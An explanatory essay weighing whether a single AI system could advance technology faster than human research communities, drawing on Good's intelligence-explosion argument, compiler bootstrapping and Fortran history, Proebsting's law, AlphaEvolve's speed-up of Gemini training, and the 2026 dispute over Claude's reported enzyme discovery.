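# Could One AI System Advance Technology Faster Than Human Research Communities?

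## The claim and what a reader needs to know to judge it

Most technologies improve through the work of many people who build on each other's results. A chip designer, for example, starts from circuits that other engineers published, tests new ones with software that other people wrote, and produces a design that others can improve. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that a sufficiently capable artificial intelligence could advance technology faster than people working this way. The strongest form of the claim is that a single AI system could improve a technology faster than the whole research community working on it. A single system here means one AI model with the software and computers that run it, though it might run as thousands of copies at once.

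For decades the dispute was theoretical, because no machine did research. By 2026 AI laboratories were using AI models for much of their own programming, and the debate shifted to measurements. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports one by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimated that one recent year of gains in benchmark scores at the AI company Anthropic would previously have taken two, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic commissioned the estimate, and METR said it was substantially uncertain. Salvaggio doubts that it supports much of what enthusiasts conclude from it, because benchmarks with answers that a computer can check favour the tasks for which laboratories train their models. Even someone who accepts the estimate can reject the claim that one AI system could outpace everyone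 else in its field, because the estimate is for a company full of people using AI.

### Good's argument

The best-known argument for the claim comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965, sometimes cited as 1966) by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the reasoning from there in steps that can be summarized as follows.

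1. People build a machine that is better than any person at every kind of intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is a kind of intellectual work, so the machine is better than people at that too.
3. The machine can therefore design a better machine than any that people can design.
4. People designed the first machine, so the second is better than the first.
5. The same reasoning applies to the second machine, which can design a third, and so on.

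Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He expected the first such machine by 2000. Chalmers adds conditions that Good left unstated. Intelligence must be something we can compare between systems, and the machines must use their abilities, which a war, a ban or their own lack of motivation could prevent.

Step 5 gives a sequence of ever better machines but doesn't specify how much better each one is, which greatly affects the outcome. If each machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, then after 25 generations the newest is nearly eleven times as good as the first. But suppose the gain halves each time, to 5 per cent, then 2.5, because the easy improvements go first. Every machine is still better than its designer, but none is ever more than 22 per cent better than the first. The premise that rules out this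 second case, which Chalmers later named the proportionality thesis, is that a given increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design (quoted in Yudkowsky, 2013, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*). Good assumed something similar. Whether the thesis is true is an empirical question about returns on research.

The argument also has a gap between steps 1 and 3. Good's definition compares the machine with any one person, but no one person designs a modern computer. The machine in step 1 would be the product of a research community, with its factories, textbooks, software and decades of failed attempts. A machine that outperforms the best engineer does not necessarily outperform all the engineers together. A defender of the argument has to add that the machine is far better than the best engineer (Good did write "far surpass"),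 that it works much faster, or that its owners can run a great many copies.

### The rival picture

The opposing view is that improvement happens across a civilisation, because people reuse one another's tools. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation and owed little to better individual brains. Language let each generation build on earlier knowledge instead of rediscovering it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored some of that knowledge in institutions. The paper's example is a Sumerian scribe who keeps grain accounts correctly without understanding what the accounting system does for the economy as a whole.

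A cognitive tool is a notation or method that lets people solve problems they could not otherwise manage. Positional numerals are an example. In Roman numerals, 47 times 23 is XLVII times XXIII, and the symbols offer very little help with the calculation. In the positional system, a digit's place fixes its value, so the 4 in 47 means forty, and the problem can be split into three times 47, which is 141, and twenty times 47, which is 940, for a total of 1,081. A child who knows the products of single digits and the rule for carrying can multiply numbers of any length. The child's brain is no better than a Roman's, but the notation makes the calculation easier, and the child did not have to invent it. Over centuries, mathematicians in India developed the decimal system with its zero, scholars writing in Arabic adopted it, and European merchants learned it from them.

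Cognitive tools also help people make further tools. Decimal notation made large tables of logarithms practical, and the tables sped up calculations for astronomers and navigators. In this kind of cumulative development, each contributor starts from what earlier contributors left behind. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* takes the idea furthest by comparing a society to a brain, in which an innovation doesn't depend on a particular innovator, just as a thought doesn't depend on a particular neuron.

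*Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) analysed 14 years of contests in which entrants could copy and alter each other's programs. Performance rose mostly through small changes to the current best entry. Successful small changes outnumbered successful large departures from that entry by 16 to 1. Each entry borrowed from only a few others, but repeated copying combined ideas from many people. This is good evidence about how a population of programmers makes progress, but weaker evidence against the claim that a single AI system could progress faster, because a machine might be able to make and test many small changes without tiring.

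An AI system would not have to start from nothing either. Laboratories train language models on an enormous written record, which includes positional numerals and everything built on them. Evans and his co-authors make this point themselves, and describe the models as a continuation of accumulated human culture. A present-day model therefore begins with the community's existing tools, and the two pictures differ on how quickly it could add new ones.

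### Programs, compilers and AI research agents

Much of the evidence on this question comes from computing, so readers need a few terms. A processor, the part of a computer that carries out instructions, can run only very simple ones in numerical form, such as fetching a number, multiplying it by another or storing the result. Programmers almost always write source code instead, which is text in a programming language, a notation with strict rules that people can read. An example is the line "total = price * quantity". A compiler is a program that translates source code into instructions the processor can run. It would turn this line into two fetches, a multiplication and a store.

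A better compiler may find a shorter or faster sequence of instructions for the same source code, so every program compiled with it can run faster without being rewritten. A compiler is itself a program, so programmers can also use it to compile its own source code, a practice called bootstrapping. Compilers are therefore an old and well-documented example of software that helps people make better software.

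An AI model is a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. By itself, it only turns input into output. An AI research agent joins the model to software that acts on the output. When the model writes a program, the software runs it and feeds the result back, and the model continues from there. In 2023, Anthropic employees copied short pieces of code out of a chat window by hand. By mid-2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, agents ran code themselves and passed hours of work to other agents. In one of the company's standard tests, an agent receives a program that trains a small AI model, with instructions to make the program run faster without failing a set of correctness checks. The agent rewrites the program, runs it, times it and tries again.

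Unlike a scientist, an agent can also be copied. A laboratory can load the same model onto more computers, and the copies all start with the same knowledge and can work at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent running time for every human workday in its research organisation by mid-August. An hour of agent running time may not advance research as much as an hour of a researcher's work. OpenAI describes its system as a research intern that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

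### Levels, rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the percentage by which something increases in a given period. The doubling time is how long it takes to become twice as large, if the rate holds. At 19 per cent a year the doubling time is four years.

Suppose a program handles 100 requests a second, and the community that maintains it doubles that figure every four years. An AI system might find one improvement that doubles the program's speed at once, after which progress continues at the old rate. Or it might speed up the research without improving today's program, so that the figure doubles every two years.

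| Year | Community alone | One immediate doubling, then the old rate | Research twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 4 | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| 8 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 25,600 |

The immediate doubling raises the level of the technology, which puts the program four years ahead and keeps it four years ahead sixteen years later. Faster research raises the rate of progress, so the lead keeps growing. News of an AI discovery is nearly always about a higher level, such as a better algorithm or a faster chip layout. Outpacing a research community requires a higher rate, so one discovery, even an impressive one, is weak evidence that an AI system can do it.

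Steady exponential growth can also be slower than the word "exponential" suggests. The philosopher David Thorstad calculates in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that a quantity growing at 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that one doubling every two years takes twenty. An intelligence explosion usually means something stronger, growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking.

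### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps to build a better AI system, which then helps to build the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the term broadly, including cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon peter out. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds "We are not there yet". Someone using Ord's definition can therefore say the process has begun while someone using Anthropic's denies it, even if they agree on the facts. Ord's definition is more useful here because it leaves open how large the effect is.

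Chalmers recounts an argument Yudkowsky published in 1996 for how the process could shorten doubling times. In it, computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' work. Once the researchers are AI programs running on those same computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers now run twice as fast, the next takes six months, and all the intervals add up to four years. Nobody expects infinite speed in year four, since physical limits would intervene. Ord points to an earlier obstacle, the time it takes to get from one improved system to the next, which he calls the generation time. If building chips or training a model takes some minimum time, the intervals cannot shrink below it. Progress may still be extremely fast, but it cannot become infinite by a fixed date.

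Self-improvement is only one route to the claim. Suppose a company stops improving a model and sets ten thousand copies of it to work on compilers. If compilers then improve twice as fast as they otherwise would, the system has sped up research without self-improvement, and the last column of the table describes this result. The economist Robin Hanson modelled something similar for a whole economy, in which the workers are software emulations of human brains, no cleverer than the people they copy. Yudkowsky summarises the outcome as a world economy that doubles in a matter of months. Conversely, an AI system might get steadily better at building AI and still do little for battery chemistry, if progress there depends on slow experiments.

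### The main positions

Good held that one machine better than people at all intellectual work would be enough to start an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky agrees that growth could be very sharp, because an AI can use its gains to improve its own thinking, whereas the inventors of agriculture and science could never use theirs to redesign their brains. By Yudkowsky's account, which Hanson had not confirmed, Hanson expects any one AI to contribute a tiny fraction of total progress, with the rest coming from the wider world economy. In a 2021 essay, which the blog post *Until Its Time Comes* quotes and answers, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang grants that recursive self-improvement is real but argues that it happens in human civilisation and not in any individual. Economists of research, notably Charles Jones, observe that new ideas get harder to find, so they think the outcome depends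 on whether added AI labour grows fast enough to compensate.

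## Defining the system, the community and the yardstick

Good's definition compares a machine with one person, while Hanson, as Yudkowsky reports it, asks how much of the world's progress any one AI would supply. These are different comparisons, so both could be right about the same machine. To judge whether an AI system outpaces a research community, a reader needs to know what counts as the system, what resources the community has, how to measure their progress, and whether they get equal time, money or computing power.

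The answer can depend on whether "one AI system" means a single copy of a model or all its copies. Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers. An AI model does a researcher's work to the same standard but 50 times as fast, and its owner runs 1,000 copies. One copy supplies the labour of 50 researchers, while all 1,000 supply the labour of 50,000, five times the field's total. The copies would duplicate some of one another's work, so five times the labour would not give five times the progress.

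### One copy, many copies or a laboratory

"Single system" can mean one running copy of a model, many copies of it, or a laboratory whose staff use it. In the example, one copy's labour equals half a per cent of the field's, so the field is much faster on most work. The copy is faster on work that can't be divided among researchers. If each step of a problem depends on the one before, the other 9,999 researchers can't help the person working on it, and the copy needs about ten weeks to do what would take that person ten years.

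With all 1,000 copies running, the system has five times the field's labour, and the comparison now favours it. However, it is less clearly one system. One owner directs the copies, but once they divide up the work and share results, they behave much like a community. Someone who thinks progress comes from social organisation could accept that the copies won and attribute the win to how they were organised.

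Suppose the model belongs to a laboratory with 200 staff, who check everything the copies produce before anyone builds on it. If each can check the work of 20 researchers, the laboratory can produce at most the work of 4,000 researchers, however many copies it runs. That is twenty times what the staff could produce alone but less than half of what the field produces, so a laboratory can truthfully report a large speed-up without outpacing the field.

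### What the community has to work with

The 10,000 researchers may have AI tools too. If the tools double each person's output, the field supplies the labour of 20,000 researchers, still less than the 50,000 supplied by the system's 1,000 copies. If the tools multiply output by six, the field supplies the labour of 60,000 and overtakes the system. It also reaches 60,000 if it can rent 1,000 copies of the same model, because it then has the system's labour plus that of its own 10,000 people. An AI system could outpace a community equipped this way only if the people held their copies back, for instance by insisting on reviewing all their work.

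The right community for comparison depends on the question. To find out how fast technology will change, one should compare the world with the system to the same world without it. Someone worried that one company might get far ahead of all others should instead compare it with rivals that have the best tools they can get. The choice also affects the arithmetic, because the copies alone have five times the labour of the researchers alone, but if the copies join the researchers, the field has six times the labour it had before.

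Hardly any computing researchers still work without AI, so the speed of a community without it must be estimated, usually from the pace of an earlier period. Anthropic's threshold of two years' progress in one year, for example, compares progress with an earlier rate, and a company could pass it while its competitors sped up just as much.

### Which measure decides

One can score progress on a single measure, in a whole field or across all technology. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give a simple example of a single measure, the time it takes to train a language model to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 model. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving it about every nine months. They add that a fuller account would include what the models can do once trained and how the gains vary with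 model size.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 hypothetical researchers work on improving one such score, which a computer can check, and that the model is good only at this kind of work. The copies supply fifty times as much labour as the people working on that score. They cannot do the other nine-tenths of the field's work, and if a better score is of little use until the rest of the work catches up, the field barely advances. If technology as a whole has, say, 10 million researchers, the copies would be half a per cent of the workforce even if they could do every job.

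Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. An AI system might become much better at optimising AI research benchmarks without becoming better at most economically valuable tasks. It might also become good at some kinds of algorithmic improvement but stay poor at others, which would eventually slow AI research itself. Success on one measure is still useful to know about, but researchers should name the measure before the work starts, because anyone who searches thousands of measures afterwards will nearly always find one on which the AI system did better than humans.

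### Equal time, money or computing power

The copies' fivefold lead assumes that both sides get the same amount of time. If they get the same amount of money instead, the result depends on what a copy costs. At 200,000 dollars a year each, the field's 10,000 researchers cost 2 billion dollars. If a copy costs 2 million, that budget pays for all 1,000 copies and the system keeps its lead. If a copy costs 20 million, the budget pays for only 100, which do the work of 5,000 people, and the field wins. Evaluators must also decide whether to count the cost of training the model. Charging all of it to one field would be unfair if the model also serves millions of other customers, but leaving it out makes the copies look cheaper than they are.

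Cunningham and colleagues define "R&D automatability" as AI's ability to make technological improvements on its own that at least match those of human researchers, at the same cost. AI could meet this definition even if regulation or slow adoption kept researchers in their jobs. The test is demanding, but it requires only parity with researchers, so a system could pass it without outpacing a research community.

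Equal computing power is the hardest condition for the AI system because, unlike human researchers, it needs some of that power to think. Suppose each side gets the computers that the field has today, and running the copies of the system takes up half of them. The copies can then run only half as many experiments as the researchers, so they would have to learn twice as much from each one to keep up. Cunningham and colleagues list computing power for experiments and for running the model among the possible bottlenecks in AI research.

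Inputs also grow during the comparison. A model's abilities depend on its algorithms and on the computing power used to train it. If a laboratory starts using AI for research in the same year that it triples its computing power, both changes will improve its next model, but only the improvement from AI research is evidence for the claim. Outsiders can rarely separate the two effects. Cunningham and colleagues say the biggest unknowns include how fast algorithms improve inside the laboratories and how research spending is split among staff, data and the two uses of computing power.

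### Credit for what the community supplied

Even with all of this settled, a comparison goes wrong if it credits the system with knowledge that the community supplied. A dispute in biology in September 2026 was about whether this had happened. It began when Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that Claude, the company's AI model, had "autonomously discovered" the enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzyme system occurs in viruses that infect bacteria and centres on a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The enzyme's gene lies near a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, which resemble those in CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

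*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) describes a search in which about 950 copies of Claude, running as agents, went through more than 200,000 known reverse transcriptases in roughly 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20. One agent noticed the repeats in raw DNA, counted them, measured the gaps between them and searched the scientific literature. Experiments by Anthropic's biologists then showed that the virus makes a series of short RNA molecules from the repeats. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and the work had not been peer reviewed when Anthropic announced it.

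Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same systems for four years (*Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The Irish Times, 2026, originally from the New York Times). Mestre came across the enzymes in 2022. His group had not published its work, but it used Claude regularly and had given it drafts of a dissertation and a manuscript, as well as an analysis of data from a 2022 experiment. Anthropic's agents later retrieved the same data as evidence. Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had used the group's material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them.

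The two sides agree on some points. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic grants that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. Anthropic credits Claude with recognising the row of repeats and an additional protein, but Mestre says his group had found both more than a year earlier. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that his work reached the model. Mestre told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that he cannot show Anthropic took his work. He now finds it more plausible that the search drew on more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

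That explanation matters more here than the accusation about training data, because it could hold even if everything Anthropic says is true. Anthropic's scientists told the agents what kind of enzyme to look for and gave them five examples. Other people had collected the DNA, built the databases and run the 2022 experiment, and the repeats stood out because biologists already knew CRISPR. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular bioscientist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists and domain experts. But Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought it was a real change that the agents had to judge for themselves what was interesting. Both points seem right. The agents contributed a search and a good piece of pattern recognition, but they relied on a great deal of existing work.

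The ratio of four years to 21 hours is therefore not a fair measure of the speed-up, because the four years cover the first sighting of the enzymes and much of the later study, while the 21 hours cover one search, without the preparation or the laboratory work. Anthropic says, according to Scripps News, that such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. By that comparison the agents were still much faster in elapsed time, but they may not have used less labour, since 950 agents working for 21 hours come to nearly 20,000 hours, or about ten working years. That figure probably overstates their effort. Goel gives 210 million tokens (the units in which AI companies measure text) for the whole search, or about three a second for each agent, so the agents may have spent much of the time waiting.

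Who found these systems first depends partly on what counts as the community's knowledge. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that he and others had been talking with Mestre about them for years. So some specialists knew about systems that were unknown to biologists who relied on journals. An outside check of the training data and the agents' transcripts could show where the idea came from. Measuring how much the AI system added would require another run in which biologists without Claude got the same databases, five examples and instruction.

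### Old tools against new ones

Mestre's group would not qualify for that second run. It had been writing code and drafting manuscripts with Anthropic's models for three years, and Mestre told the New York Times that he had "completely switched" his way of doing science. The case therefore compared AI with researchers who were already using it.

The opposite mistake is to compare an AI that has modern tools with people who lack them. Suppose, in another invented case, that an agent makes a program 30 per cent faster in one day, and that a team in 2010 took a year to do the same. The agent looks 365 times as fast, partly because it has faster computers, automatic tests and a large stock of free software. Today's programmers might need 90 days with the same tools, and ten if they also had an AI assistant. The agent's lead would then be tenfold, and most of the original 365-fold gap would be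 due to tools that other people had built.

Unequal tools can also put the AI system at a disadvantage. A biologist can run experiments in a laboratory, but an agent that can only search databases cannot. It would be fair to let technicians carry out the experiments the agent requests when testing how well it reasons, but a measure of how fast the technology improves should count those technicians among the inputs.

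### Turning the claim into a testable sentence

Someone who claims that an AI system could outpace a research community should be able to answer these questions:

1. How many copies of which model are running, and what do people do for them?
2. Who is in the community, and which AI tools does it have?
3. What is the measure, and who chose it before the work began?
4. Do the two sides get equal time, equal money or equal computing power?
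5. What knowledge and equipment does each side start with, and can it use the other's new results?
6. How long does the comparison run, and how large a lead would count?

For compilers, the answers might produce this prediction: "A thousand copies of one model and all other compiler developers will start from today's best published compiler, with the same budget. The developers will have today's AI tools, and the copies will get no human help after the first instruction. In twelve months, the copies will cut the running time of a fixed set of programs by at least twice as much as the developers will, with both sides running the programs on the same processors." The model's owner would have to keep the copies' results private for the year, because other developers would otherwise build on them. The copies would also have to work without anything those developers published that year.

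## Examining how compilers and programming languages improved

Programmers have used compilers to build better compilers for more than sixty years. If software tended towards runaway self-improvement, it should have appeared here. In the New Yorker essay *Why Computers Won’t Make Themselves Smarter*, Ted Chiang (2021) uses this history to argue against Good's intelligence explosion. Chiang accepts that a compiler can improve itself, but points out that the improvement stops after one round and that human programmers supplied all the ideas for it.

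### How a compiler compiles itself

Suppose a programmer has a compiler for C, a widely used programming language, and is unhappy with it. This compiler, which Chiang calls CompilerZero, is slow, and so are the programs it produces. The programmer thinks of better ways to translate C into instructions and writes a new compiler that uses them. The new compiler's source code is also in C, so a processor can't run it until some compiler has translated it, and the only one available is CompilerZero. From there the process goes like this:

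1. CompilerZero translates the new source code into a program, CompilerOne. CompilerOne uses the better translation methods, so it produces fast programs. It is slow itself, though, because CompilerZero produced it.
2. CompilerOne translates the same source code into CompilerTwo, which uses the same methods and is also fast.
3. CompilerTwo translates the same source code and produces another copy of CompilerTwo.

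These invented figures are for new methods that make programs run three times as fast. CompilerOne starts out slower than CompilerZero because better translation takes more analysis.

| Compiler | Time it takes to compile a large program | Time that program then takes to run |
|---|---|---|
| CompilerZero | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| CompilerOne | 90 seconds | 10 seconds |
| CompilerTwo | 30 seconds | 10 seconds |
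| Result of a further round | 30 seconds | 10 seconds |

The process stops because a compiler's output depends only on the source code it receives and the translation methods it contains. CompilerOne and CompilerTwo come from the same source code, so they contain the same methods and turn any given program into the same instructions. They differ only in how long they take. If either one translates the compiler's own source code, the result is CompilerTwo, no matter how often the step is repeated. The developers of GCC, a free compiler that dates from 1987, use this as a check. Their standard build compiles the compiler three times and compares the last two results, and a difference means something has gone wrong.

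To get a better compiler than CompilerTwo, someone has to think of a better translation method and put it into the source code. Chiang notes that the gap between a CompilerZero and a CompilerTwo can be much wider today than it was in the 1960s, and credits all of that progress to human programmers.

John Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, names Corrado Böhm as the first person to describe a compiler in its own language, in 1954. The first compiler for a new language has no earlier compiler to translate it. In 1962 Tim Hart and Mike Levin at MIT solved this problem for Lisp by using its existing interpreter, a program that carries out source code directly, without translating it first. They wrote a Lisp compiler in Lisp, ran it on the interpreter, and gave it its own source code as input. The output was a compiler made of machine instructions, which could run without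 the interpreter. This version ran much faster, but it used only the translation methods that Hart and Levin had written.

Chiang's account of compilers seems right, but its bearing on AI is less clear, because an AI system that writes software changes source code, which a compiler never does. Chiang calls compilers a useful precedent and says the essay doesn't prove that an intelligence explosion is impossible.

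The essay also argues that a compiler can do more for a program when its designers know what the program is for. Halide is a language only for image processing, and its compiler can match or beat code that experts write by hand. But Halide lacks the features needed to write a compiler, so a Halide compiler can't compile itself. General-purpose compilers can compile themselves, but they have trouble matching expert programmers. Chiang doubts that anyone can optimise an AI system without limit for every possible task, and notes that the AI programs of the time played chess or answered quiz questions. That observation is out of date, since one language model can now write a compiler and search a biological database. It is still unclear how far a system can improve at everything at once.

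### IBM's first Fortran compiler

In the early 1950s programmers wrote nearly every machine instruction themselves. Some systems automated part of the work, but they made the computer run five or ten times slower, and most programmers had concluded that no machine could write efficient programs. Backus, who worked at IBM, had an economic reason to try, since programming and debugging accounted for up to three-quarters of the cost of running a computer. In late 1953 he proposed a compiler for IBM's next scientific computer, the 704, and a language to go with it, which became Fortran.

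The group thought that designing the language would be easy compared with getting the compiler to produce programs almost as fast as those people wrote by hand. Much of scientific computing consists of working through tables of numbers. In a table with 100 rows, stored one column after another, the entry in row 3 of column 7 lies 602 places after the first entry, because six full columns and two more entries come before it. A simple compiler would insert instructions to calculate this position, with a multiplication, every time the program needed an entry. A skilled programmer going along row 3 would notice that each entry lies exactly 100 places after the previous one, and would keep adding 100 instead. Robert Nelson, who had joined the project as a technical typist, and Irving Ziller invented a way for the compiler to detect when this shortcut was safe.

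Nelson and Ziller then found it very hard to decide which of these positions each index register should hold at any moment, because the 704 had only three of these fast storage places. Backus suggested that they pretend the machine had an unlimited number and leave the shortage to a later stage. Lois Haibt then wrote a section that simulated the program to estimate how often each part would run, and Sheldon Best, on loan from MIT, wrote one that used those estimates to assign the three real registers. Backus thinks Best's method may have influenced later compilers more than any other part of the system.

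In late 1954 and early 1955, the Fortran group told customers that its compiler would be ready in about six months. The estimate stayed at six months until the group finished in April 1957. By its own count, the work took 18 person-years. The group had expected Fortran to cut the work of writing and correcting a program to less than a fifth, and its early experience was consistent with this. By the autumn of 1958, about 66 IBM 704 computers were in use, and Fortran was producing more than half of their instructions.

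The compiler sometimes astonished the people who had written it by rearranging calculations in ways they wouldn't have thought of themselves, although whoever had written the relevant section could always explain what had happened. A program can therefore produce results that its programmers did not foresee, even when it uses only the methods they gave it.

Fortran counts slightly against the view that progress comes from large communities. The Fortran group's 1957 paper has thirteen authors, and Backus says they were alone in trying to produce really efficient programs. Nelson and Ziller's section of the compiler had no equal until the middle or late 1960s. The group also took little from other people's designs. It learned in May 1954 that J. H. Laning and Neal Zierler at MIT had an algebraic compiler, but its own plans were already well under way. It later obtained a rough translation of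 a similar proposal by the Swiss computer scientist Heinz Rutishauser but hardly read it. It had never heard of the language that Konrad Zuse had completed in Germany in 1945.

On the other hand, the group borrowed people from an aircraft manufacturer, MIT and a government laboratory, and for months after the release it relied on telegrams and phone calls from users across the country to find the remaining errors. Fortran was also a one-time jump, like an immediate doubling followed by progress at the old rate. The same company's later Fortran IV compiler produced slower programs than its Fortran II compiler. A small, concentrated team got about ten years ahead on one measure, but there is no sign that it could have done so again every few years.

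### Shared compilers and borrowed ideas

Later languages drew in far more people. *The Algol 60 Report* (1960) defined Algol, a language that many groups then tried to implement separately. Shape of Code's *21 algol 60 compilers in 1962* (2024) counts 21 compilers within two years, 14 of which handled only part of the language. They ran on computers whose memory held a few tens of thousands of characters. Much of this effort must have been duplicated, with each group meeting the same difficulties. After a book on how to implement Algol 60 came out in 1964, newcomers could read about solutions that the first groups had to find for themselves.

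Sharing a compiler's code helps other developers more than sharing a description of how to write one. LLVM, which Chris Lattner and Vikram Adve began at the University of Illinois in 2000, is a set of compiler parts that many languages use. A front end for each language translates source code into a common intermediate form. Optimisers improve that form, and a back end for each kind of processor turns it into instructions. With this common form, supporting ten languages on ten kinds of processor takes ten front ends and ten back ends instead of a hundred separate translators. Someone who improves a shared optimiser to speed up C programs also speeds up Swift and Rust programs. Thousands of people have contributed to LLVM, many of them employees of competing companies.

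Ideas can also pass between languages that share no code, as happened with memory management. A program that reserves memory has to release it exactly once. If it never does, it slowly uses up more and more, and if it releases the same memory twice, it may crash. In C, the programmer has to write both steps by hand. In the early 1980s Bjarne Stroustrup, who was extending C into the language C++, added destructors, clean-up code that runs automatically when the program has finished with something. Rust, a language that Graydon Hoare started in 2006, has an equivalent called Drop, and its reference manual lists C++ as the source of the approach. Rust's designers combined it with ideas from research languages, so that the compiler rejects most programs that would misuse memory.

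The idea then reached programmers using Zig, a newer language that deliberately leaves out automatic clean-up of this kind so that every step is visible in the source code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how the team behind Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, kept finding memory errors in its Zig code. The team first tried imitating some of Rust's memory-handling types in Zig. By then the idea had spread from C++ to Rust to a Zig program over about forty years, and the people involved had not needed each other's permission or even any contact with each other.

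### How fast compilers improve

In 1998 Todd Proebsting, a compiler researcher at Microsoft, made a deliberately rough estimate that advances in compiler optimisation double the speed of programs every 18 years. Switching off a good modern compiler's optimisations makes typical programs run about four times slower, and researchers had by then been working on optimisation for about 36 years. A factor of four is two doublings, or one every 18 years. This is equivalent to a gain of just under 4 per cent a year, compounded.

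Compilers improved very slowly by the standards of computing. According to the popular version of Moore's law, processor speed doubled every 18 months, a factor of 4,096 over 18 years, while compilers contributed a factor of two. Compiler progress was also much slower than recent progress in algorithms for training language models. *On Proebsting's Law* (2022) quotes Proebsting's conclusion that researchers might do better to work on making programmers more productive.

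Computational Complexity (2015), a blog about theoretical computer science, links to a paper that it describes as evidence for the estimate. It also notes that the estimate may be too low, because some optimisations eventually move into the processor, where they count as hardware progress. Switching the optimiser off is also an imperfect test because programmers write differently when they know a compiler will improve their code, so a program from 2026 might slow down more without its optimiser than one from 1960 would have. A cleaner test would compile the same old program with old and new compilers and run both versions on the same processor. Even this would miss compilers' effect on how people program. Fortran, for example, cut programming work to a fifth in a few years, a gain that the speed of the finished program doesn't measure.

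Still, because the baseline rate is low, a single year of the contest imagined earlier between a thousand copies of a model and all other compiler developers would be a poor test of whether the copies had raised the rate of progress. At Proebsting's rate, the developers would cut running times by about 3.8 per cent in the year. To do twice as well, the copies would need a cut of 7.6 per cent, which they might achieve with one or two good tricks that they could never repeat. The contest would have to last long enough for the easy tricks to run out.

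### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training time

Compilers stop improving themselves because they don't write new source code. AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, does. It combines language models with evolutionary search, in which a program keeps the best of many variations and varies them again. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works:

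1. A programmer writes instructions for the task, supplies some starting code, and supplies an evaluator, which is a program that scores any new version.
2. AlphaEvolve picks earlier versions from its database and gives them to a language model, which proposes changes.
3. It compiles the new versions and runs the evaluator on them.
4. The best correct versions go into the database, and the cycle starts again.

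The system also tries to keep the database varied, rather than filled with slight variations of one program. This resembles what happened in the programming contests that Miu and colleagues analysed, except that here a model proposes the changes.

One of the tasks, part of Google's own AI development, was to speed up a kernel, a small routine that does a great deal of arithmetic on an AI chip. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made the kernel, which is used in training Gemini models, 23 per cent faster, and that this cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so an AI system had helped slightly to build its successor.

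The kernel's share of the original training time, *s*, can be calculated from the two percentages. A routine that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 1/1.23, or about 81.3 per cent, of its previous time, a saving of 18.7 per cent. This cut the total training time by 1 per cent, so 0.187 × *s* = 0.01, and *s* is about 5.3 per cent. (If "23 per cent faster" meant that the kernel took 23 per cent less time, *s* would be 4.3 per cent.) Even an infinitely fast kernel could therefore have saved only about 5 per cent of the training time. To halve the training time, AlphaEvolve would have to find about 69 successive savings of 1 per cent, in many different parts of the process.

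A shorter training run is also a limited sort of self-improvement. If training takes three months, a 1 per cent saving is about 22 hours, and Google ends up with the same model. The new Gemini resembles CompilerTwo, which did the same work as CompilerOne in less time. But CompilerTwo can only reproduce itself, whereas AlphaEvolve can search the training code again for other improvements, so Chiang's reason for expecting the process to stop doesn't apply to AlphaEvolve. The process might still slow down, because the easiest savings may go first or because people have to keep finding tasks that an evaluator can score.

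### A C compiler from sixteen agents

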